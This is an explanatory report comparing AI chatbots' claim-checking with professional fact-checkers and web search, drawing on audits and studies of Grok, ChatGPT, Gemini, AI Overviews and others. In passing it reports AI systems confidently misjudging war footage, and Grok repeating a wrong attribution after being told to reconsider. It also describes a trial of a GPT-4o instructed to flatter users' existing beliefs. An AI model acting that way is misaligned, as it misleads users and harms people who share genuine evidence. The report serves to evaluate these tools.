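Such errors matter for claim-checking because many false claims are themselves overgeneralisations of something true. In a recent example from KFF's newsletter, a committee that advises the US Food and Drug Administration recommended approving an mRNA flu vaccine from Moderna for adults aged 50 and over. A physician with more than 600,000 followers then told people to avoid flu vaccines, implying that all of them would be mRNA vaccines by the following season. An overgeneralised summary leaves out the details needed to correct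 this claim, which are that the vote concerned one vaccine and one age group and that the agency hadn't yet approved the vaccine.

Another case in the same newsletter would be harder to check. A CDC-led study estimated that the 2025–26 COVID-19 vaccine reduced emergency department visits and hospitalisations for the disease by at least 50%. The agency's acting director, Jay Bhattacharya, had cancelled the study's publication in the CDC's weekly report because he objected to its method. The method compares the vaccination rate among patients who test positive with the rate among patients who have the same symptoms but test negative. A medical journal later published the study with a commentary defending the method as long-standing and widely used.

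Suppose someone sees the headline "COVID vaccine cuts infections in half" and asks a chatbot whether it is true. The study behind the headline measured emergency visits and hospital stays, so it doesn't support the claim about infections. It covered one season's vaccine, and its result is an estimate. If the chatbot answers "yes, a CDC study found this", it overstates the research. Replying that "the CDC's director rejected the study" could lead the user to wrongly dismiss a finding that other experts defend. A useful answer would correct the headline and still say that the vaccine appears to have kept people out of hospital.

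## How AI verdicts compare with those of human fact-checkers

The rate at which AI agrees with fact-checkers is hard to interpret without knowing how often fact-checkers agree with each other. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand asked professional fact-checkers to rate posts that people on X had questioned, then compared their ratings with Grok's and Perplexity's. In an earlier version of the paper, based on 100 posts, the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren report that in a later version, three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed 59.3% of the time.

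| | Agrees with a fact-checker | Fact-checkers agree with each other | Gap | AI rate as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok bot, 100 posts | 54.5% | 64.0% | 9.5 points | 85% |
| Perplexity bot, 100 posts | 57.7% | 64.0% | 6.3 points | 90% |
| Grok-3, 188 posts | 57.9% | 59.3% | 1.4 points | 98% |

In the earlier version, both bots agreed with fact-checkers significantly less often than fact-checkers agreed with each other. In the later version, Grok-3 came within 1.4 points of the human rate. The gap narrowed more because fact-checkers' agreement with each other fell by 4.7 points than because Grok's agreement with them rose by 3.4. With 188 posts, each rate could be off by up to about seven points, so the true gap could be zero or several times larger than 1.4.

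An assistant could in principle agree with human fact-checkers more often than they agree with each other. Suppose every post is either true or false, and each fact-checker gets three-quarters of them right and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two fact-checkers would then agree on 62.5% of posts, because they would both be right on 56.25% and both wrong on 6.25%. An assistant that was always right would agree with each of them 75% of the time. Matching the human rate therefore suggests that an assistant is about as reliable as one fact-checker working alone. Published fact-checks are held to a higher standard than that. At PolitiFact, for instance, a panel of editors debates each rating.

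Much of the disagreement is probably about posts that are partly true. One fact-checker might call the headline about the doctor who died after a COVID-19 vaccination true, because he did die, and another might call it misleading, because the vaccine probably didn't kill him. On posts that both rated, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and in only 13.6% of cases did one say true and the other false. In the remaining third or so, they differed by less. Wack and Warren met the same difficulty when they had two people read 100 of Grok's replies and classify the verdict in each. The two readers agreed on 84% of the replies, but on 99% of those that both classed as true or false.

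Grok does better when researchers reach it through its programming interface, which lets software send questions straight to the model. In the earlier version of the paper, the versions of Grok tested this way agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and their rate was not significantly different from the human one. Nobody has established why, but on X, Grok has to work out which claim in a thread the person means and post a short reply within about a minute, whereas a researcher can send a clearly framed claim and ask for a rating on a fixed scale. Timing may matter even more, because the bot usually answers while a post is new, and researchers ask later, when there may be news reports and fact-checks for the model to find. If timing is the main reason, using the programming interface wouldn't help someone who asks about an hour-old post.

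### The PolitiFact test

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on far more claims and used PolitiFact's published ratings as the correct answers. The researchers gave each model a claim and the name of the person or source behind it, and asked for one of PolitiFact's six labels, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". A model could also answer that it didn't have enough information. The main results cover 6,137 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and 2024.

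The researchers scored the models with a measure called macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For a single label, such as "False", the calculation is:

precision = the share of claims the model labelled "False" that PolitiFact also rated "False"

recall = the share of claims PolitiFact rated "False" that the model also labelled "False"

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model labels 100 claims "False" and PolitiFact agrees on 60 of them, the model's precision for that label is 0.6. If PolitiFact also rated another 60 claims "False" that the model labelled differently, the model's recall is 0.5 and its F1, which combines precision and recall, is about 0.55. Macro F1 is the average of the six labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Picking labels at random would give a macro F1 of no more than about 0.17.

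Answering from memory alone, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, so the weakest did no better than guessing. Models that reason through intermediate steps before answering scored 0.06 higher on average, though one of Google's scored slightly lower. Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal, but Google's scored lower with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash with search included a link in only 14 of its answers.

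The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the few summaries that best matched the claim. With these summaries, the models' scores more than tripled on average. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center reports that the best model scored 0.27 without them, and GPT-4o's scores in each condition can be estimated from this figure.

| What GPT-4o could use | Macro F1 |
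|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.27 |
| Web search | About 0.77 |
| PolitiFact summaries | 0.90 |
| Web search and PolitiFact summaries | About 0.93 |

The 0.90 score is less impressive than it looks because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the top six for 98% of claims, so the model mostly had to recognise the matching article and copy its rating. Web search allowed a similar shortcut, and GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. The test is good evidence that a model can find and relay an existing human verdict, but much weaker evidence of how well it can judge claims that nobody has checked. The memory-only scores don't measure that well either, since fact-checkers wouldn't work from memory.

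DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by how well they reason about it. Their results fit that conclusion, but giving a model the answer is a weak test of its reasoning.

The six labels also make the test hard. When PolitiFact's label was "Pants on Fire", an answer of "False" got no more credit than "True". The paper cites an early test by Hoes, Altay and Bermeo (2023) in which GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when the only options were true and false. DeVerna and colleagues didn't ask a second group of fact-checkers to label the same claims, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. If the disagreement over posts on X is any guide, it could be well below 1.

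All 15 models date from March 2025 or earlier. They came from OpenAI (including GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini), Google (Gemini 2.0), Meta (Llama 3.2) and DeepSeek (V3 and R1). Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with the models people use in late 2026.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from a test of answering news questions rather than judging claims. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues gave six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News stories (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). GPT-4o mini, which DeVerna and colleagues had also tested, got 69.0% right, GPT-5 got 85.0% and Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6%. Finding a detail in a news story is easier than judging a disputed claim, but both depend on search, which held back the models in the PolitiFact test. Google's models gained nothing from search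 in that test but were among the best on the BBC questions. The PolitiFact scores therefore probably understate what current assistants can do.

### Audits that start from false claims

NewsGuard's results look much worse. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, on ten false claims from the news and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) announces another round with the same design but gives no overall rate.

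The rate of false information changes a lot from one round to the next. NewsGuard (2025) counted false information in 94 of 330 responses in June 2025, or 28%. The share was 20% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and 35% in August, according to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).

| Round | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer | Debunked it |
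|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The choice of claims probably explains most of the difference between months, since the chatbots are unlikely to have become much better in July and much worse in August. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) links June's high rate to a surge of breaking news, including the start of the Israel–Iran war.

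The year-on-year comparison is also less clear than the headline about a near doubling suggests. NewsGuard notes that in August 2024 chatbots repeated the false claim or declined to answer 49% of the time, so the share of debunks rose from 51% to 65% over the year. Chatbots gave more right answers and more wrong ones because they had stopped declining. Whether that left users better off depends on how many used to look elsewhere when a chatbot declined.

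Scores for individual chatbots are based on few answers. Euronews (2025) reports that in August 2025 the share of answers containing a false claim was 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 47% for Perplexity, which had no such answers a year earlier. The 330 responses in June work out at 30 per chatbot, or three for each claim. At that sample size, 10% is three answers, so one claim that a chatbot gets wrong all three times adds ten points to its score.

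The wording of the questions also raises the error rate. In a 2024 audit of Russian propaganda that Axios described, NewsGuard used three prompts for each claim. One was neutral, one assumed that the claim was true, and one came from a "malign actor" who wanted help spreading it. Three prompts per claim would also account for the 330 responses in June 2025. The third prompt is a reasonable test of whether chatbots will help propagandists, but few people who doubt a claim would ask about it that way.

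Since February 2026, Full Fact's reporters have written a neutral question that a reader might ask about each claim they are checking, and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their article. In the first five months they found 39 major errors, six of them when they asked again after publication. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

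The published list shows where the models went wrong. Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 concern a picture or video, such as an AI-generated image of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane. Grok appears in 23 of the 33, ChatGPT in nine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the Gemini models, in seven. On X, by contrast, only about one request in 20 was to check whether an image or video was authentic, though that figure is probably too low.

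These audits are useful for finding weaknesses, but they overstate how often an ordinary user gets a wrong verdict. The claims are false or misleading, many were new, and fact-checkers picked them because they were convincing enough to spread. Suppose a chatbot repeats 28% of the false claims on such a list and wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. If half the claims people ask about are true, as seems to be the case on X, it would be wrong 16.5% of the time. If everyday falsehoods are easier and it repeats only 10% of them, it would be wrong 7.5% of the time. The 5% and 10% are made up, but the example shows how much the error rate depends on the mix of claims.

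A list of falsehoods also can't reveal wrong rejections, so a chatbot that called every claim false would get a perfect score from NewsGuard.

### Breaking news and war footage

Chatbots can handle new events well when a reliable report exists. In the BBC test, four of the six got more than 90% of questions right about events reported within the previous day. Scores were 16 to 17 points lower on average when the chatbots had no list of options to choose from, which is how people normally ask. The BBC had already published the answer to every question, and most mistakes came from failing to find it. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that in 38.8% of errors the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it relied on a page about the same subject that gave different facts. When the researchers asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian,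 one model answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site, while the BBC Hindi article gave 7%.

The models did much worse on questions that contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in some of the questions, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four models that had scored 88% to 96% on the original questions fell to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but chose the right final answer only 55% of the time. Asking "Is this true?" is therefore probably safer than asking a question that takes the claim for granted, such as "Why did the minister say this?"

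During a war, people often ask chatbots about claims before anyone has published a reliable answer. DFRLab found that about half of Grok's posts on the Israel–Iran conflict in mid-June 2025 dealt with misinformation and verification. The clearest example was an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under the video 353 times, and it replied 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% said the damage was real but placed it at a different airport. People who asked within the same minute could get opposite answers. Grok also said the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" appeared in the video, though its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

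The 31% figure applies to one video, not to the roughly 130,000 posts that DFRLab collected. Grok did better on a viral claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said that it couldn't verify the claim. So it can decline to give a verdict when it has no evidence, at least on a written claim.

Grok made similar mistakes with footage when the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, six days after the BBC test in which Grok 4 had scored 95.0%. The Irish public broadcaster RTÉ describes several in *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. When a user posted a video of a fire at Glasgow's Central Station and said it showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, Grok agreed. When Full Fact asked about the same video, ChatGPT gave a precise date and a street in Tel Aviv, both of which were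 wrong.

Grok also dismissed real footage. It attributed a genuine video of fires along a Tehran boulevard to a 2017 wildfire in California, and repeated this after X's head of product told it to reconsider. It identified footage of a bombed girls' school in Minab, where at least 160 people died, as an attack in Kabul in 2021. Such errors can harm people who share real evidence. In August 2025, Grok misidentified an AFP photograph of a starving girl in Gaza as an old picture from Yemen, and people publicly accused a French politician of spreading disinformation because he had posted it.

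These mistakes happen because, in the first hours after an attack, nobody has yet traced a particular clip, so there is no reliable page showing where it came from. If the assistant searches for what the clip seems to show, it finds accurate news of the attack itself, which makes an old or fake clip look plausible. DFRLab saw this with an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings, which Grok judged to be real after citing genuine coverage from CBS News, CNN and Newsweek.

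Images are also harder to search for than words. Searching for a quotation can lead straight to its source, but a description such as "a tall building on fire at night" fits thousands of videos. Human fact-checkers look for details they can compare. When posts claimed that Iran had sunk the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, PolitiFact compared the deck markings in the video with photographs of the real ship and found that they didn't match. Fact-checkers can also wait to publish until they have an answer, whereas Grok is expected to reply within a minute.

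The same weakness affects AI programs that write Community Notes. Columbia Journalism Review describes one that told readers a new video of a "No Kings" protest was old. The program later corrected itself.

### Dependence on published fact-checks

Other people who asked Grok about the Minab school got better answers because fact-checkers had traced the footage. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site, linked key videos to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* reports that Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February, 147 times on the day of the attack and 214 times the day after. By 8 April, Grok had mentioned the site 560 times in 17 languages.

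ASL19 runs Factnameh and counted only replies that named the site, so its figures don't show how often Grok was right. Factnameh found in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* that Grok often failed during the war and gave inconsistent answers in Persian and English. The 560 mentions are also very few compared with the tens of thousands of fact-checks Grok posts every day. But only about three in ten of Grok's fact-checks name a source, so it may have relied on fact-checkers' work much more often than its replies show.

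Community Notes can have the same effect. Grok began citing a note under the airport video a minute after the note appeared, and cited it 67 times in replies calling the video fake. In some other replies, it still called the footage real.

AI assistants' reliance on published fact-checks makes their rates of agreement with fact-checkers harder to interpret. If an assistant has read a fact-checker's article, its agreement with that fact-checker is weak evidence that it could have checked the claim alone. The reliance also means that new fact-checks matter even to people who only ask an assistant.

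The number of fact-checking projects has so far fallen only slightly, from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 437. The losses Ryan lists include The Washington Post's Fact Checker column, which had run for almost 20 years. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* also recorded about 6% fewer fact-checking articles than the year before.

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 organisations in 71 countries. Only 22.6% of them called their finances sustainable, while 67.2% said they were vulnerable and 8.8% said they were in crisis. In 2025, 38.3% cut full-time staff and 23.4% added some. They also covered fewer subjects. The share that checked public health claims fell from 95.6% to 86.1%, and the share that checked climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%.

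AI probably isn't the main cause of these financial problems. Fact-checkers' largest sources of income are grants and Meta's fact-checking programme, and the programme's average share of their revenue fell from 45.5% to 34.3% in a year. TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. The end of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, also reduced media funding around the world.

The survey doesn't show a general loss of audience either. In 2025, 62% of organisations said their audience grew and 13.9% said it shrank. But the question covered audiences of every kind, so an organisation that gained viewers on TikTok while losing readers to AI summaries could still report growth. When the network asked which formats work best for reaching new audiences, 72.3% of organisations named short videos and 18.2% named long written reports. If fact-checkers shift effort to video, assistants may have fewer detailed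 articles to draw on, even if just as many people see the fact-checkers' work.

AI companies get most of this material for free. Only 2.9% of the organisations had a formal agreement with an AI company, and 96.4% had no paywall on their fact-checks. While 14.6% said they block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, 22.6% didn't know whether they do. Blocking may protect a site's traffic, but it can also prevent an assistant from finding the fact-check when somebody asks about the claim. Jacobson reports that the media executive Peter Erdelyi urged fact-checkers to sell services to businesses, such as monitoring misinformation for insurers. That might keep fact-checkers in business, but assistants wouldn't have access to the work they sold.

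Volunteers may not fill the gap. Indicator reports that AI programs wrote about 18% of the Community Notes rated "helpful" on X in early January 2026, up from 11% in December. When Grok cites a note, it may be relying on another AI model. People still rate the notes, which provides some protection, but the verdict is less independent than it appears.

### A test that would settle the comparison

The best head-to-head test so far compares AI with volunteers. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran a program that wrote 1,614 Community Notes on X between November 2025 and January 2026, and compared them with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. Raters near the political centre rated the AI notes about ten percentage points higher, even though they could see which notes came from AI. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings, especially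 on the right, and there was no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. But X only let AI programs write about a post after enough users had flagged it, so people usually wrote their notes earlier and collected more ratings. To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher for helpfulness, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. This is good evidence that AI can write notes that people like at least as much as those of volunteers. The scores don't measure accuracy, because raters can find a wrong note helpful. The comparison is also with volunteers rather than professional fact-checkers.

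To compare AI with professionals, researchers should start with a random sample of real verification requests, including images and claims that turn out to be true. They would give each request to the consumer versions of current assistants on the day it was made. Three fact-checkers would investigate the same claims without seeing the AI answers or each other's verdicts. Some weeks later, when more evidence had come out, a separate panel would decide the correct verdicts without knowing which assistant or fact-checker had given each answer. Researchers could then score each assistant and fact-checker against the panel, counting true claims judged false separately from false claims judged true.

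Measuring the gap between AI and human accuracy to within about three percentage points could take a sample of roughly 2,000 claims, more than ten times as many as Renault and colleagues used. If each of the three fact-checkers spent two hours on every claim, they would need 12,000 hours in total, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. A few hundred claims would be enough to detect a gap of ten points, and even that would be more useful than another list of errors.

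Researchers should also test each assistant a second time with fact-checking sites and Community Notes removed from its search results. If its accuracy hardly changed, that would be strong evidence that it can assess claims independently. A sharp fall would mean it was mostly repeating verdicts people had already reached.

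## How AI answers compare with web search

Without chatbots, many people who doubt a claim would type it into a search engine, so for them the comparison with search matters more than the comparison with fact-checkers.

### When searching makes a false story more believable

People trying to spot misinformation are often advised to look the story up. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021. They showed Americans popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and asked them to search online before judging whether each article was true. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as correct.

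Searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles in all five experiments. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Experiment | Who was compared | More people called false articles true | More people called true articles true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. New articles | Same people, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
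| 3. Same articles, months later | Same people, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. COVID-19 articles | Same people, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. New articles, Google required | Separate groups | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

The last column roughly measures the change in discernment. It rose in the two experiments that compared separate groups and fell in the three that asked the same people twice. Those three had no group that reconsidered without searching, and many people had already accepted the true articles, which left less room for improvement. So the experiments are good evidence that searching can make false stories more believable, but they don't show that it makes people worse at telling true from false overall.

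Search misleads people most easily when few reliable pages discuss a claim. Researchers call this a data void. Mainstream outlets may ignore a false story, fact-checkers may not have reached it yet, and low-quality sites copy it from one another, so a search returns several pages that seem to confirm it. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's Google results. Of those looking up a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those looking up a true one.

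Belief in false articles rose among people whose search results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers didn't control who got which results, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the searches people typed are consistent with unreliable results raising belief. One false article warned that the US faced an "engineered famine", a phrase that reliable outlets were unlikely to use. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" did.

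The fact-checkers in these experiments often disagreed. When Aslett and colleagues rechecked four studies using only the false articles whose verdict didn't depend on a single fact-checker, the results were in the same direction but were no longer statistically significant in two of them.

Search can also help people judge misleading claims. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them. Their average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The study was small, and people didn't find the videos very credible to begin with.

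### The British trial

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, compared chatbots with search engines. The researchers recruited 1,147 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned 584 of them to a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and 563 to an internet search engine.

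Participants first rated 16 statements, half of them true, on a seven-point scale from disagree to agree. The statements covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Participants then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, and rated all the statements again. Their ratings on the other two topics showed how much ratings change without research.

Chatbot users and search users both got better at telling true statements from false ones. With chatbots, average agreement rose by 0.13 points for true statements and fell by 0.18 for false ones, widening the gap between them by 0.31 points. With search, the changes were 0.08 and 0.10, which widened the gap by 0.18. These improvements are modest compared with the average gap of about one point.

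The raw averages were better for chatbots than for search, but the difference almost vanished in the researchers' statistical model, which took the unresearched topics into account. On the model's scale, doing research improved discernment by 0.26, while chatbots and search differed by 0.02.

This result doesn't prove that chatbots and web search are equally good. The plausible range for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, and the researchers had decided in advance that only differences within 0.05 of zero were negligible. They count the range covering this whole zone as evidence of "no difference", but the usual rule is that the range must fit inside the zone. The benefit of using a chatbot could be about a third smaller than that of search, or 50% larger.

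Chatbots saved a little time. People spent 17.9 minutes on the two topics with a chatbot and 19.8 minutes with search, and the researchers estimated the saving at 6% to 10%.

In a follow-up with 1,711 people, some participants used a version of GPT-4o instructed to support whatever they already believed about the issue, and others used a version instructed to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed beliefs in true and false statements noticeably more or less than ordinary GPT-4o did (difference 0.03, plausible range −0.06 to 0.12).

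This is only somewhat reassuring about flattery, because the instructions specified which opinion to support, and a model can argue for tighter or looser immigration rules without getting any facts wrong. Instructing the model to defend a particular false claim would be a harder test.

The trial also differs from ordinary claim-checking. The researchers chose the topics and paid people to spend a while on them in one session, whereas someone who doubts a post may spend only a minute checking it. The chatbots tested are now old, and the researchers note that they didn't test the newer kind that can search the web. They also left out models known for a strong political slant.

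The British searchers became better informed, while the Americans in the earlier experiments became more likely to believe false stories. What they looked up probably explains much of the difference. There is plenty of reliable writing on immigration or climate change in the UK, but there may be almost none on a false article published yesterday. The British trial therefore provides little evidence about how chatbots and search compare when someone looks up a new rumour.

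### Foreign propaganda

NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, such as "Did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

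An answer counted as a debunk only if it began with a correct reply or a challenge to the false premise, analysed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the chatbots' answers, roughly 135 of 180, met this standard. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot pointed out the mistake.

NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge a false story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

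| | How often it debunked the false story | Complete failures, compared with ordinary search results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | About three-quarters of the time | Fewer |
| AI search summaries | More than half the time, but less often than chatbots | More |

The test graded both search and chatbots leniently. A page of search results passed if it had one good link, even if most people would have clicked on a different one, and a misleading chatbot answer avoided a complete failure if it had a warning near the end. Some of the search results came from Yandex, a Russian search engine, which may have made search look worse on Russian propaganda than it would for someone using Google.

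Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the stories. Bing's AI summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed to debunk the stories. Most people use Google, so the summaries a typical user sees are probably better than the average for all summaries.

Google said, fairly, that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. Like NewsGuard's own audits, the test also used only false stories, so it couldn't show whether the tools wrongly rejected true ones. It is still the most useful recent comparison because it put the same questions to current chatbots and search engines at about the same time.

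Data voids are a problem for chatbots too. Morgan Wack told NPR that in his research, AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. An ordinary results page at least lets users see the shortage, but a chatbot, as Popular Science points out, is more likely to put together an answer and present it confidently.

### AI summaries above the results

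Web searches now sometimes return an AI answer that the user didn't ask for. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches on Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches, 26.6% of health searches and 7.5% of political ones.

The researchers used an AI model to split the summaries into 98,020 separate claims and compare each with the pages the summary cited. The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. They didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. One summary said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a page it cited said the mission would only loop around the Moon.

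The summaries' sources didn't support 11% of the individual claims. Popular Science reported this as 11% of results, but a typical summary contained about 12 claims, and 58% of summaries had at least one unsupported claim.

An unsupported claim may still be true, since its sources may just not mention it. The researchers also couldn't read the social media pages that some summaries cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. Health and politics had the highest shares of supported claims, at 94.8% and 93.7%, though the health figure comes from only 74 summaries.

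A newer study of health questions found much weaker support for AI answers in the pages they cite. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 questions to Google in September 2026 and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the checkable statements.

The difficulty of the questions can't explain much of the gap. They were longer and harder than most searches, with a median of 31 words, but even on the simplest ones the automated checker found support for only 52% of statements, compared with 46% on the most complex. The difference in method probably matters more. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the summary cited, while Agnoli and colleagues seem to have looked only at the pages attached to each statement. Their checker was also stricter than human readers. In a sample of 100 statements,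 the checker found support for 54% and the readers for 67%, which still leaves a third that went beyond their sources.

Agnoli and colleagues also used an AI model to grade the summaries against criteria that doctors had written for each question. For 2,065 of the summaries, the doctors had listed inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of these summaries made at least one of them. The summaries did better on emergencies, where 94.9% referred people to care with the right urgency. Omissions accounted for most of the points lost on accuracy and completeness. Many of the questions were requests for personal advice, so these figures aren't error rates for checking claims.

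Summaries that were well supported by their sources were no more accurate than the rest, and those without citations scored about the same as those with them. The 11% figure measures how far readers can rely on the links to confirm what a summary says, so it is a poor guide to how often AI Overviews are wrong.

AI summaries probably rely on slightly weaker sources than the top few search results, which are the ones people mostly read. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 for credibility and found an average of 0.73 for the sites that summaries cited, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But half of those links went to social media and similar sites, often far down the page, and the top three results scored slightly higher than the summaries' sources. Agnoli and colleagues compared the summaries' sources with the top five results and also found a small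 advantage for ordinary search, which gave more prominence to hospitals and government health services and less to commercial sites such as WebMD.

AI summaries replace visits to web pages to a large extent. In a field experiment, Agarwal and Sen, in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, found that clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% when an AI Overview appeared, and people were no more satisfied with their searches. A browser extension hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group, so the drop in clicks can't simply reflect the kinds of questions that bring up a summary. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the 1,065 participants used Chrome on desktop computers, and that searches ending without any click rose by 34.5%.

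Few people open the sources cited in AI search summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the summaries also cut traffic to English Wikipedia, which many people use to check claims, by about 15%.

AI answers can also change which articles people see. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment in which The Washington Post showed some readers an AI answer above the results when they searched its website. The paper concludes that the answers led readers as a group to spread their attention across a more diverse range of articles. But every article came from the same newspaper, so readers were unlikely to land on an unreliable site.

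Fewer clicks could help or hurt someone checking a claim. A person who pastes in a false headline may be better off with a summary that calls it false than with a page of sites repeating it. But if the summary is wrong, the best chance of finding out is to open the links below it, which fewer people now do.

### How the wording changes the answer

People who believe a claim tend to ask about it differently from people who doubt it. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) put 100 claims to four assistants, both as a user who wanted to verify the claim and as a believer looking for confirmation. They then rated the sources the assistants cited.

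| Assistant | Credible sources, all prompts | Low-credibility sources, when verifying | Low-credibility sources, when believing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 75.2% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 71.4% | 1.9% | 2.2% |

The wording made little difference to the share of low-credibility sources. Even GPT-4o's increase of about one percentage point could be chance. The subject mattered more, and GPT-4o's share reached 4.6% on the war in Ukraine. ChatGPT typically cited 14 to 20 sources per conversation, so even a small share can affect many conversations, and about one in seven included a disinformation site.

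All the claims came from published fact-checks, so the assistants had good pages to find. The researchers rated the sources and whether they supported the answers, but not whether the verdicts were right.

In late 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues asked chatbots from five companies about nine conspiracy theories for their paper *Just Asking Questions* (2026). They used both neutral questions, such as "Who killed JFK?", and leading ones, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones.

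Leading questions drew slightly better responses, probably because a question that states the theory gives the chatbot something to correct. A good answer to "Who killed JFK?" doesn't need to rebut a false claim, because the question doesn't contain one. The choice of chatbot made a much bigger difference. Perplexity pushed back most consistently, while a "fun mode" of Grok often joked about the theories and pointed users to websites that promoted them. The versions tested are now out of date, and the researchers asked only single questions, so a believer who kept arguing might have met less resistance.

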